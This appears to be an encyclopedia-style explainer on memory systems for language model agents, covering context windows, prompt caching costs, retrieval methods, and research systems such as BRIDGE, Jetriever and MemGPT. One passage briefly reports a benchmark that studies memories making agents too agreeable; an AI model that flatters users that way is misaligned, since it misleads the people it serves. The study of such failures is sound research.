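# Background memory for language model agents: separate memory models and retrieval during the task

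## How agents store and recall information

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools to open files, run commands or search the web, and then acting on the results. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. What an agent found out an hour ago, or in a session last month, can affect its next action only if the system recorded it and includes that record in the model's current input. The software that does this is called agent memory. It can be as simple as a text file that the program loads at the start of every session, or it can be a second language model that takes notes, corrects them and supplies them to the first model while it works.

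### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs, and most other agents run much the same one. The program joins its instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, for instance to run a test. If the model returns a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

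A step is a single model call in this cycle. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and may contain hundreds of steps. The harness is the ordinary code that assembles the prompt and runs the tools. In a system with more than one model, the main agent does the user's task, and a memory model maintains the notes.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, which expects forty rows in a report and finds none. The code being tested is correct, but a nightly job wipes the test database and nobody has reloaded the data since. The agent discovered the nightly wipe last month and wrote a one-line note about it. If that note is in its prompt, the agent will probably make the test load its own data. Otherwise, it may spend an hour rewriting a correct query.

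A model can use a note only if the note is in its context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the company's four current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. A few hundred tool outputs can fill that much space, and OpenAI doubles its input prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Accuracy and recall also fall as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. When a conversation grows too long, the harness usually compacts it by replacing the history with a much shorter summary.

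### Why a known fact may change nothing

The note about the nightly wipe can fail to help for quite different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

An agent may fail to recall a fact because its memory system never stored it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents a benchmark of tool tasks that span several sessions. A user mentions a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and the agent must act on it in a later session without any other way to find it. In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of these tasks. One of the memory designs compared used hand-written rules to extract facts into a table. When a general-purpose language model replaced those rules, success on IT tasks that combined several facts dropped from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught.

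The note can also be stored but never reach the model's context window. *Keep It InMind* (2026) documents this failure with facts such as a user's nut allergy. Most of the memory systems tested answered direct questions about such facts almost perfectly, even after 38 intervening sessions. When a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in 0.8% to 5.6% of runs with one embedding model (the component that measures similarity between texts) and in 2.4% to 12.0% with another. One system recalled the allergy when asked about it, then recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. A user who checks an agent's memory with direct questions would therefore trust it far too much.

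Finally, an agent can have a fact in its context window and still fail to act on it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested each of 1,000 user preferences in two ways. They asked about the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"), and separately they set a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Four of their sixteen systems had the whole conversation in the window, about 30,000 tokens, so retrieval could not fail. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall. The best systems in the study managed about two-thirds. Adding Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, raised GPT-4o-mini's share to 54.6%. A separate memory can therefore be useful even when the whole conversation fits in the window, because an agent sometimes acts on a short restatement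 of a fact when it would not act on the original passage.

In the same experiment, Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini recalled a preference but did not act on it. They first pasted in the original conversation passage, which repaired 30.7% of the cases. They count these as retrieval failures. For the rest, they pasted in the preference as a plain sentence ("This user has a pollen allergy"). This repaired another 53.0%, where the model had evidently had the passage but not inferred the preference from it. In the remaining 16.2%, the model still did not act on the preference when given the plain sentence.

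The results for tool calls are similar. In 55 episodes of the benchmark by Mishra and Mishra, the search placed the correct, most recent value in gpt-4.1-mini's context, and the agent acted on it in 30. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic check misses values that the agent reformatted. Searches also tended to return an outdated value next to the current one, so some of the 25 failures were wrong choices between the two. An agent may also have good reason not to act on a retrieved value. Claude Opus 4.8 quoted remembered refund amounts but declined to pay them because it could not establish that anyone had authorised them.

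*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether stored memories make agents too agreeable. Across three memory systems, it attributes 61% to 62% of errors to what happened after the agent had received the relevant memory. Its tasks are likely to produce that kind of error, so the share may be lower in ordinary work. On long tasks, a fact can also gradually lose its influence while it is still in the context window, which the literature calls behavioural state decay. The number of notes retrieved is therefore weak evidence that a memory system works, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues.

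### Writing, consolidating and surfacing

A memory system has three jobs, which different components can do at different times. The first is writing, which stores a note about something that happened. The second is consolidating, which later merges duplicate notes, corrects errors and deletes what is no longer useful. The third is bringing a note back into the context window, which is ordinary retrieval if the main agent asks for the note and surfacing if something else adds it unasked.

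Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, call the jobs formation, evolution and retrieval, and write them as functions *F*, *E* and *R*:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *E*( *F*(*M*ₜ, *φ*ₜ) )

*m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*)

*a*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

Here *M*ₜ is the content of the store at step *t*, and *φ*ₜ is what the step produced, such as a tool output or a piece of reasoning. *F* turns *φ*ₜ into candidate notes, and *E* fits them into the store. *R* selects a memory *m*ₜ based on the store, the agent's current observation *o*ₜ and the task *Q*. The agent's policy *π* (the model with its prompt) then chooses the action *a*ₜ.

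None of these functions has to run at every step. Some systems call *R* once, at *t* = 0, and leave *m*ₜ empty from then on. That would be too early in the invented case, because the request to repair a failing test contains no hint of a missing dataset. The agent sees the first hint only when it runs the test and the output shows zero rows.

### How a search finds a note

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes for a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Vector search computes the embedding of a query and returns the stored notes whose embeddings lie closest to it. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) gives the usual formula:

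Read(*q*; *B*) = Top-*K* over *e* in *B* of cos( *φ*(*q*), *φ*(*n*ₑ ⊕ *s*ₑ) )

In this formula, *φ* is the embedding model, *q* is the query and *B* is the store. The term *n*ₑ ⊕ *s*ₑ is the name of note *e* joined to its text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The search keeps the *K* notes with the highest cosines.

Keyword search finds notes that share words with the query. The standard method, BM25, adds to a note's score for each query word it contains. Rare words add more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the method corrects for long notes. BM25 works well for exact strings such as function names and error codes, but it doesn't treat "erase" and "wipe" as synonyms.

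A reranker is a model that reads the query together with each of the few dozen notes returned by a faster search, then reorders the notes by relevance. It is slower than the first search but usually more accurate, because it compares the query and each note directly. It cannot recover a note that the first search missed.

Many systems combine retrieval methods. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares systems including Mem0, which relies on vector search, and Zep, which also uses BM25 and follows links in a graph of facts. All of these methods rank notes largely by how closely they resemble or connect to the query, so they can miss a relevant note that has little in common with it. For example, a sentence about a nightly job may explain an error message about forty missing rows but share little of its wording or topic. Zhou and colleagues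 also found that retrieval accuracy drops considerably as more time passes between the evidence and the question.

### Why changing early text is expensive

Where a system places a retrieved note in the prompt greatly affects how much computation the model needs. For each token it processes, a language model computes vectors called keys and values, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The key-value cache stores these vectors so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new word of output. A token's keys and values can depend on the text before it but not on the text after it, so they stay valid as long as the preceding text does not change.

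A prompt cache extends the same saving across requests. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes how OpenAI stores the key-value state for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins identically. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, any change to the cached beginning forces the system to recompute everything after the change.

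The prices make the difference concrete. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* reference for developers lists $0.20 per million tokens for reading from the cache and $10 per million for writing to it with a five-minute lifetime. Suppose the conversation about the failing test has reached 200,000 tokens and the harness wants to add a note of 100 tokens:

- At the end of the prompt, the model reads 200,000 tokens from the cache for $0.04 and processes the note for a tenth of a cent.
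- At the very top, nothing matches any more, and the system processes and stores all 200,100 tokens again for $2.00.

Ignoring the growth of the conversation itself, a block of memories at the top of the prompt that changed at each of fifty steps would cost about $100 in input, compared with about $2 for notes appended at the end. This model charges unusually more for a cache write than for a read. The ratio is 12.5 to 1 on most older Claude models and at the listed prices for GPT-6 Astra.

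Harness designers therefore add new messages instead of editing old ones. Bolin explains that when a user changes the working directory during a Codex session, the harness adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old message as it was. A memory system that works during the task can likewise add its notes at the end, where they pile up and may contradict earlier ones, or it can keep one organized block near the top, in which case the model must reprocess the text that follows each revision.

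### Who decides, and when

Nearly all designs can be classified by what determines that a memory is needed, and when. In some, the user's request triggers a search and its words serve as the query. In others, the main agent decides, as in MemGPT, a 2023 system in which the model moves text in and out of its own context window. Retrieval can also follow fixed code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes at the start of every session, whichever limit comes first. Alternatively, a second model can follow the work and decide when a memory is needed. Tidying the stored memories between sessions requires guessing what future tasks will need, because there is no current task.

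| Who decides | Before the task | At each step | In parallel with the task | Between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Its words become the search query | – | – | – |
| Main agent | Opens its notes before starting | Calls a search tool when it sees a need | – | Reviews its own notes |
| Fixed code | Loads a notes file | Searches after every tool error | Starts a search while the model is working | Deletes notes past a set age |
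| Second model | Picks notes that suit the request | Checks the latest step and may add a reminder | Takes notes without holding up the agent | Merges and corrects notes |

In the invented example, a search on the user's words would probably miss the note about the wipe. The main agent would find the note if it searched for the cause of an empty table. A rule that triggers a search after every error would at least do so at the right time. A second model might connect the zero rows with the nightly job if it had the note.

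"Separate" can refer here to a separate model, a separate process or a separate time, and a system can have one without the others. Claude Code compacts a conversation in a separate request to the same model. *Auto-Dreamer* uses a separate model at a separate time. Its trained consolidator rewrites parts of the store offline, without changing the main agent or its search. Mishra and Mishra varied only the model. In their pilot, gpt-4.1-mini both did the tasks and produced the memories. In a larger run, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks, while gpt-4.1-mini still produced the memories in the same way.

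Using a different model also adds a cost because, as Anthropic points out, each model has its own cache. Claude Code's compaction request can read the conversation from the cache at the low price if the cache has not expired. A second model that needs the full history has to process all of it from the beginning, even if the main agent has just done so.

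## Searching memory before the task begins

In a retrieve-then-execute design, the harness searches the memory store once, when a request arrives. It adds the results to the prompt and starts the main agent, and nothing reads the store again until the next request. The request serves as the search query, so the agent does not have to judge when to look something up. Because the results enter the prompt before the first step, every later step can read them from the prompt cache at the lower price for cached tokens.

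*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source framework for personal agents, gives another reason for searching early, which is that an agent that learns of a constraint halfway through a task may already have violated it. The alternative is on-demand retrieval, in which the agent calls a search tool when it sees a need. According to the paper, most production systems use both.

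### How BRIDGE works

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a deliberately minimal retrieve-then-execute system. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching text and adding it to a prompt before a model answers. BRIDGE has no knowledge graph and does not revise old memories. The paper proposes it as a baseline that any more complex memory system should beat.

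BRIDGE divides the history into blocks. A block ends when a session ends, or at 2,000 tokens if the session runs longer. A language model then writes an observation note about each block. The note records the user's preferences, decisions and changes of plan, and quotes any unusual wording. The model's input also includes the ten most recent notes, which give it some context from earlier sessions. BRIDGE stores the note, its embedding and the block's original text.

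When a request arrives, BRIDGE ranks the blocks in two ways. One ranking uses the cosine between the embeddings of the request and the note. The other uses BM25 on the note and the original text together, so an exact phrase can still match even if the note paraphrased it. BRIDGE keeps the top 60 blocks from each ranking and combines them by reciprocal rank fusion:

score(*B*) = 1 / (60 + *r*_cos(*B*)) + 1 / (60 + *r*_BM25(*B*))

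Here *r*_cos(*B*) and *r*_BM25(*B*) are the positions of block *B* in the two rankings. The formula uses positions because the scores are on different scales. A cosine never exceeds 1, while a BM25 score has no fixed maximum.

Suppose the request is to fix the failing report test, and the rankings (invented here) place three of the stored sessions as follows:

| Session | Cosine rank | BM25 rank | Score |
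|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the report's query | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 |
| Discussion of unreliable tests | 4 | 5 | 1/64 + 1/65 = 0.0310 |
| Server maintenance, with a remark about the nightly wipe | 25 | 40 | 1/85 + 1/100 = 0.0218 |

The discussion of unreliable tests scores highest of the three, although neither ranking put it first. Because of the constant 60, first place is worth only slightly more than fourth (0.0164 against 0.0156), so a block ranked fairly high in both rankings outscores one ranked very high in only one. The session with the remark about the wipe scores lowest of the three and reaches the prompt only if fewer than ten blocks in the whole store score higher.

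BRIDGE selects the ten blocks with the highest scores. It includes the original text of the three with the highest cosines and only the notes for the other seven. It then sorts all ten by date and passes them, with the request, to the reader, the model that produces the answer in a single call. BRIDGE instructs the reader to let later statements override earlier ones and to apply remembered rules even if the request does not mention them.

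Liu and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Without the original text, accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said earlier fell by 30.2 percentage points. Without the sorting by date, accuracy on facts that had changed over time fell by 7.7 points. Combining two rankings is a compromise. On one set of questions about updated facts, BM25 alone reached 73.9%, the combination 52.2% and cosine alone 36.1%, but results on other kinds of question were worse with BM25 alone.

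### Results on questions about the past

In most memory benchmarks, a system receives a long history and then answers questions about it. Liu and colleagues ran BRIDGE on three of these benchmarks and compared it with the best published memory system that used the same reader.

| Benchmark | Reader | BRIDGE | Best published memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o | 84.6% | EmergenceMem, 86.0% |
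| BEAM (histories of 100,000 tokens) | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.370 | LIGHT, 0.345 |
| EverMemBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4% | MemOS, 5.7 points lower |
| EverMemBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | MemOS, 6.3 points lower |

BRIDGE's lead on EverMemBench is statistically clear. On LongMemEval-S the confidence intervals overlap, and its lead on BEAM depends on one of the benchmark's ten abilities, ordering events. Without that ability, BRIDGE scores 0.360 and LIGHT scores 0.375. The figures for the other systems come from their own publications and use different prompts and amounts of retrieved text, so one can conclude only that the systems perform about equally on LongMemEval-S and BEAM.

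BRIDGE gets these results with about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens of prompt per question. On EverMemBench, a reader given the whole history of about a million tokens still did better, by 7.1 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of memory system. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the notes and answered the questions, BRIDGE's score on LongMemEval-S rose to 90.9%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot distinguish one memory design from another. The benchmarks test whether a system can find a fact when someone asks for it. In practice, users mostly ask for new work and expect the agent to remember what is relevant to it.

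### Requests that never mention the memory

To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote five sets of scenarios, which they call probes. Each scenario has a dated history and a request for ordinary work, and the right response depends on something in the history that the request does not mention. In one scenario, while reviewing an incident, the user mentions in passing that every public endpoint (an address where a web service accepts requests) must have rate limiting, which restricts how often a client can call it. Seven sessions later, the user asks for a new endpoint that resets forgotten passwords. The response passes only if the code includes rate limiting.

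The five probes differ in what the history contains:

- Stated rule: the user mentions a requirement once, in a session about something else.
- Stated ban: the user mentions a forbidden method once, and the later request is one that most programmers would solve with that method.
- Demonstrated style: six sessions contain code that follows the same conventions, which nobody ever states.
- Demonstrated procedure: the user handles four past cases with the same steps, again without stating them as a procedure.
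- Rule over several turns: the histories are those of the stated-rule probe, but a simulated user continues the conversation for five turns.

Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with Mem0, LangMem and Graphiti. Mem0 compares each fact it extracts with those it already stores, then adds, updates or deletes entries. LangMem, a library from the company LangChain, stores each memory as a record with a type (such as "preference" or "project constraint"), a content field and the supporting evidence. Mem0 and LangMem each returned up to 20 entries per request. Graphiti, the graph of facts behind Zep, records when each fact was valid. The researchers configured each system as its documentation recommends and told every reader to apply remembered rules unprompted.

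GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, read the retrieved memories and wrote the responses for all four systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them. For reference, GPT-5 read the complete history with no memory system. The table gives pass rates in percent for 20 scenarios per probe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
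| Stated rule | 40 (20–60) | 80 (60–95) | 70 (50–90) | 35 (15–55) | 90 (75–100) |
| Stated ban | 75 (55–90) | 90 (75–100) | 65 (45–85) | 55 (35–75) | 95 (85–100) |
| Demonstrated style | 46 (31–62) | 47 (31–62) | 76 (65–86) | 81 (72–89) | 95 (88–100) |
| Demonstrated procedure | 50 (39–60) | 55 (43–66) | 49 (35–62) | 88 (77–96) | 84 (73–94) |
| Rule over several turns | 55 (35–75) | 75 (55–90) | 70 (50–90) | 40 (20–60) | 95 (85–100) |

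LangMem does best when the user stated a rule, and BRIDGE does best when the user only demonstrated a pattern, probably because the two systems store the past differently. LangMem gives a rule its own record, which the reader is unlikely to miss. In BRIDGE's note about the incident review, the same rule is one phrase among many. But no sentence in the history states a demonstrated pattern, so a system that extracts facts has nothing to extract. A note about a whole session can still preserve the order of the steps. When Liu and colleagues rewrote LangMem's instructions to look for recurring patterns, its score on procedures rose from 53.5% to 67.4%, still well below BRIDGE's, and its score on style barely changed.

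With 20 scenarios, one scenario shifts the pass rate on a rule probe by 5 points, and Liu and colleagues do not interpret differences below about 15 points. The two main gaps persisted over four runs. LangMem averaged 78.9% on stated rules and BRIDGE 42.7%, while on procedures BRIDGE averaged 88.9% and LangMem 57.8%. In 87 further scenarios from hospitals, legal departments and corporate finance, each kind of probe had the same leader as before. The size of the lead is less certain. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, BRIDGE's lead on procedures over the next best system shrank from 33 points to 16, and when GPT-4.1-mini graded them, it shrank to 4.

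LangMem's advantage also depends on a tidy history. Liu and colleagues lengthened the histories of the stated-rule probe from 10 sessions to 24, first with unrelated topics and then with topics close to the rule:

| Stated-rule probe | BRIDGE | LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 38.9% (17–61) | 83.3% (67–100) |
| 24 sessions, unrelated topics | 33.3% (12–60) | 61.5% (33–86) |
| 24 sessions, similar topics | 43.8% (20–69) | 42.9% (15–69) |

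A separate record for the rule no longer helped once the store held many similar entries. BRIDGE's lead on procedures held up better. It shrank when the history contained only two demonstrations (81.1% against 56.5%) but did not disappear, and BRIDGE also stayed ahead when the user demonstrated a second, unrelated procedure as well.

### Why the obvious remedy fails

Since each system has its strengths, one could send each request to the system that suits it. Dividing the probes perfectly between LangMem and BRIDGE would average 82.8%, compared with 69.2% for LangMem alone. However, this requires knowing which kind of memory a request needs. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 only the text of the requests, with three different prompts, and asked whether each request called for a stated rule or a demonstrated pattern. The models were right 49% to 61% of the time, compared with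 60% for always answering "rule".

This result follows from the design of the probes, whose requests contain no hint of the memory they depend on. Real requests will often contain some hint. When they do not, analyzing the request more carefully cannot help, and the system needs another source of information, such as the stored notes themselves or what the agent finds once it starts to work.

### Retrieved but not applied

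In all 20 scenarios with stated rules, the ten blocks that BRIDGE retrieved included the one containing the rule. The reader still failed to apply the rule in 13 scenarios, and in 12 of those its prompt included the user's original words. In the other, the password scenario, it had only the note. It wrote a working endpoint without rate limiting and ended by suggesting that the user "consider" adding it. With LangMem's record in the prompt, the same model built the limit into the code.

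The perfect retrieval score on the original histories is weak evidence that BRIDGE searches well. Those histories have ten sessions, most of them probably short enough for a single block, and BRIDGE returns ten blocks, so it was almost certain to return the rule. The longer histories are a better test, and BRIDGE still retrieved the rule in 19 of 20 scenarios with unrelated topics and in 17 of 20 with similar ones.

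Liu and colleagues then changed how they presented the retrieved material to the reader. In an extra call, GPT-4.1-mini read the ten notes and listed up to six standing rules the user had set for future work. BRIDGE placed this list at the top of the prompt and left everything else unchanged.

| Stated-rule probe | Original | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE, unchanged | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| With a general summary at the top | 40.0% | 66.7% |
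| With standing rules at the top | 94.7% | 78.9% |

The unchanged system scored 52.6% in this run and 35% in the earlier one, so the probe is noisy, but the rise to 94.7% (18 of 19 graded responses) is much larger than the difference between runs. The general summary used the same extra call and did not help on the original probe, so the gain there comes from picking out the rules. This comparison is weaker because only the heading above the rules included an instruction to apply them. On the hardest version of the probe, the summary alone recovered much of the gain.

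This repair adds a model call between retrieval and execution. The call reads what the search returned and decides what the reader should notice, which is part of what a memory model does. Liu and colleagues present it as a diagnosis, not a proposed method. The call never sees the request, so it can only look for rules that apply in general, and a list of six rules would be too short for a user who has set fifty.

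A stronger model might not need the repair. GPT-5 followed 90% of the stated rules when its prompt contained the whole history, including the same passing remarks. But it was also told explicitly to identify all applicable rules before answering and to check its response against them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions. With BRIDGE's blocks, Llama 3.3 70B did much better than GPT-4.1-mini on stated bans (82.4% against 55.0%) but only slightly better on stated rules (42.1% against 35.0%). Qwen2.5 7B did worse on both.

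The probes have other limits. A model wrote the scenarios, and people checked only a sample of the graded responses. The grader checked only whether each response followed the remembered rule or pattern, not whether it was good in other ways. Most importantly for agents, the tests are static. The reader gets a request and some memories and writes an answer without running tools or learning anything along the way.

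### What a single early search assumes

A search before the work begins can succeed only if the request resembles the memory, the need for the memory is apparent at the start, one read is enough, and the agent uses what it receives. All four conditions are hard to meet in the case of the failing test, where the agent needs its old note about the nightly wipe.

The request and the note share the word "test" and little else. *Keep It InMind*, the study with the nut allergy and the macarons, measured how much such a mismatch hurts performance. GPT-5-mini gave a suitable answer in 84.0% of the 125 tasks when the decisive fact was in its prompt. When a memory system had to retrieve the fact first, the best configuration reached 16.0%, and Mem0 reached 3.2% or 6.4% depending on the embedding model. *Keep It InMind* selected tasks in which the request and the fact had low similarity, so these results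 show how severe the failure is but provide little evidence of how common it is.

This seems to contradict BRIDGE's results, where the search found the memory but the reader did not use it. However, the two experiments differ in how much of the store the search returned. BRIDGE retrieved ten blocks from a history of ten sessions, whereas the systems in *Keep It InMind* had to pick out one remark from 47 sessions. In a large store, the first problem is probably finding the right memory, and then using it. *Keep It InMind* also tested a method without search, in which GPT-5-mini maintained a file of at most 200 lines about the user that was always in the prompt. The score rose to 68.8%. A coding agent could keep the note about the wipe in such a file, but it would have to recognise in advance that the note is worth one of the 200 lines.

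Even a perfect search engine would have trouble retrieving the note, because a retrieve-then-execute system finishes searching before the task begins, and the need for the note becomes apparent only when the agent runs the test and sees zero rows.

One read may also return only part of what the agent needs. Suppose one session mentions the nightly wipe and another explains that tests must load their data through a particular script, because an earlier shortcut corrupted the shared database. An agent that retrieves only the note from the first session will find the cause but may then repeat the earlier shortcut. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls this the gap between relevance and sufficiency. Its system, QEMem, assembles evidence for a question, checks what is missing and searches the store again for it. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations,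 the paper reports 91.43% accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, 7.6 points above the best competing system. QEMem also makes other changes, so the repeated search accounts for only part of that gain.

Retrieving more memories before the task can lower performance, so it is not a safe substitute for searching again during the task. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, gave small models memories that a larger model, GPT-5-mini, had produced while solving tasks. Before each task, the small model received a general plan and one worked example for each part of the task. Increasing the number of examples per part from one to five reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, from 49.4% to 33.3%. The additional examples matched the task less well and apparently misled the model. A larger model would probably handle the extra examples better.

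The same experiment is good evidence for retrieve-then-execute where its assumptions hold. The plan and the examples alone raised Qwen3-4B's success on AppWorld from 14.9% to 47.0%. Kim and colleagues also added a later lookup. When a tool call fails, the harness appends an example of that function used correctly to the error message. This raised Qwen3-4B to 49.4%, changed two other models' results by less than a point and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 30.4% to 27.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the models read before they started. However, the formal description of the method uses the same tasks to produce memories and to test the models, which would make a close match in the store unusually likely. The later lookup is also narrow, since it searches by the name of the failed function. In the nightly wipe example, it would search for the name of the program that runs the tests.

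Finally, the agent has to act on the note. Mishra and Mishra found that in tasks that required combining several facts, agents ignored up to half of them, even with a clean transcript of all earlier sessions in the prompt. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) reports that agents do not reliably use a remembered value as an argument in a tool call when the value lies in the middle of a long history. BRIDGE's repair would not help with the nightly wipe either, because the extra call prompts the model for rules that the user has imposed and instructs it to leave out technical background, which includes the nightly wipe.

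Finding out which of these things went wrong requires recording more than whether the note was retrieved. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) proposes giving each memory that reaches an agent separate labels for whether it applied to what the agent was doing at that moment, whether the evidence supports it, whether it told the agent anything new, what it influenced, and whether that influence helped. If the note about the wipe arrives and the agent rewrites the query anyway, the note would be labeled relevant but without influence. The labels also allow for a memory that the agent was right to ignore. For example, if someone switched off the nightly job last week, the note is false, and an agent that checks the schedule first does better than one that trusts its memory.

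### Imagining the task before searching

An agent might find useful memories that don't resemble the request, and partly solve the problem of timing, by thinking through the task before it searches. Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2026) call this prospection-guided retrieval in *Thinking Ahead*. A language model generates the steps the request will probably involve, and the system searches memory for each step as well as for the request.

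The procedure first clarifies the request with any stored facts that match it very closely. The model then writes a plan with steps *s*₁ to *s*_L, either as a simple sequence or as a tree with alternative branches. With *φ*(*x*) for the facts that a search for *x* returns, the first set of results is

*R* = *φ*(*q*) ∪ *φ*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *φ*(*s*_L)

where *q* is the request. Each search for a step returns at most five facts. The model next revises the plan in the light of *R*, and the system searches again for each revised step and adds any new facts to *R*. It stops when a round brings in fewer than five new facts, or after ten rounds.

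In one example, a user asks whether to pre-order a newly announced game. The first plan includes checking the price and the user's budget. Searches for the planned steps bring up a note that the money for a March trip is off limits and another that the user wants to finish one game before starting the next. Both notes are close to a step in the plan, though neither has much in common with the request.

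Chopra and colleagues tested the method on MemoryQuest, a benchmark they built from 535 requests. Each requires three to five stored facts that have little similarity to the request. The method found 72.3% of the required facts, compared with 25.6% for the graph version of Mem0. It found every required fact for 32.6% of requests, compared with 1.5% for Mem0.

The comparison with Mem0 exaggerates how much imagining the task helps. A plain search of the method's own store of facts, using only the request, already found 58% of what was needed, so about two-thirds of the difference from Mem0 has some other cause, perhaps the way the facts were extracted. The first round of planning raised the figure to 67.7%, and the revisions raised it to 72.3%. Some of this improvement may come from returning more facts, about 35 per request compared with 20 for the plain search. On two benchmarks by other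 researchers, the method did better than its competitors but found the required fact for only 28.6% and 22.9% of requests. It needs four to five model calls per request, including the one that writes the answer.

For the failing test, a sensible plan might be to run the test, read the query and check that the database contains data. Searching memory for that last step would probably find the note about the wipe, but a model that assumes the query is wrong may never think to include the step. *Keep It InMind* makes this objection to any method that guesses before it searches. If a user with a cat asks about lilies as a table decoration, the model needs to search for "does the user keep a cat?". To do that, it has to remember that lilies poison cats and pick out cats from everything else that lilies might harm. One system in that study could plan and repeat its searches for up to fifteen steps,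 and scored 4.8% and 7.2% with the two embedding models. The study did not test prospection-guided retrieval itself.

A newer approach avoids the guessing by examining every stored memory. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Keep It InMind*, notes that the possible links between a request and a user's life are endless, but the number of stored memories is finite. The system passes the request and one memory at a time to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. This is the probability that the memory contains information needed for a good answer, even if that information is only indirectly relevant. The system then adds the five memories with the highest probabilities to the prompt.

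On the tasks from *Keep It InMind*, Li and colleagues ranked the needed exchange first out of 241 in 84.8% of cases, while BM25 did so in at most 1.6%. With the five best exchanges in its prompt, GPT-5-mini answered suitably in 76.0% of tasks, close to its 84.0% when given the fact directly. General knowledge alone does not produce this ranking. In a comparison on 20 tasks, Jev and the language model Qwen3.5-9B each placed the needed exchange among the top 50 in 18 tasks, but Jev ranked it first in 17 and Qwen3.5-9B in only 8. Qwen3.5-9B gave high scores to too many memories that were merely plausible.

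Scoring all 241 exchanges costs $0.008 per request. The cost grows in proportion to the number of exchanges stored, so searching 100,000 would cost about $3.50. A cheap first search could reduce the number of exchanges to score, but Li and colleagues point out that it would discard the very memories that do not resemble the request.

Jetriever does not require a note to resemble the request, but it still estimates the note's usefulness from the request alone. If the request is to fix a failing test, a note about nightly wipes is plausibly useful, but so are notes about flaky tests, changed interfaces and slow servers, and the request gives no reason to prefer any of them.

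## When the agent manages its own memory

A memory search run before the task begins can't take into account what the agent discovers while working. One remedy is to give the main agent tools for reading and writing memory and let it decide when to use them. For example, if the agent sees that a report has zero rows, it can search its notes for "empty test database".

### MemGPT

Packer, Wooders and colleagues built an early system of this kind, *MemGPT* (2023), when GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time. They took the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its much larger disk so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and two databases serve as the disk.

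The context window contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes and the recent messages, preceded by a summary of older ones. The model edits the notes by calling functions. It can also search two databases, one that keeps every message of the conversation and one that holds whatever text the model decides to store there. The model can ask to run again right after a function call, which lets it search several times before it replies.

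When the prompt fills a set share of the context window, such as 70%, the harness inserts a warning that older messages will soon be removed. The model can then save anything important. Once the window is full, the harness removes the oldest messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and combines them with the previous summary into a new summary. The removed messages stay in the database.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the five previous sessions, and 92.5% when it could search their full text through MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was worse at calling functions, improved from 38.7% to 66.9%. These questions explicitly mention a past conversation, which gives the model a clear cue to search.

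MemGPT was less good at judging when to keep searching. In a test with questions answered from Wikipedia, the article with the answer often ranked below the first dozen search results, and MemGPT often stopped paging through the results before it had seen them all. The agent also has to interrupt its task to manage its memory. Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, later moved much of that work to a second agent.

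### How many lookups a step can afford

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, argue that designers restrict agents to one memory search per turn mainly because memory stores are slow. A database on a remote server takes about 110 milliseconds to answer, while a store that runs inside the agent's own process takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

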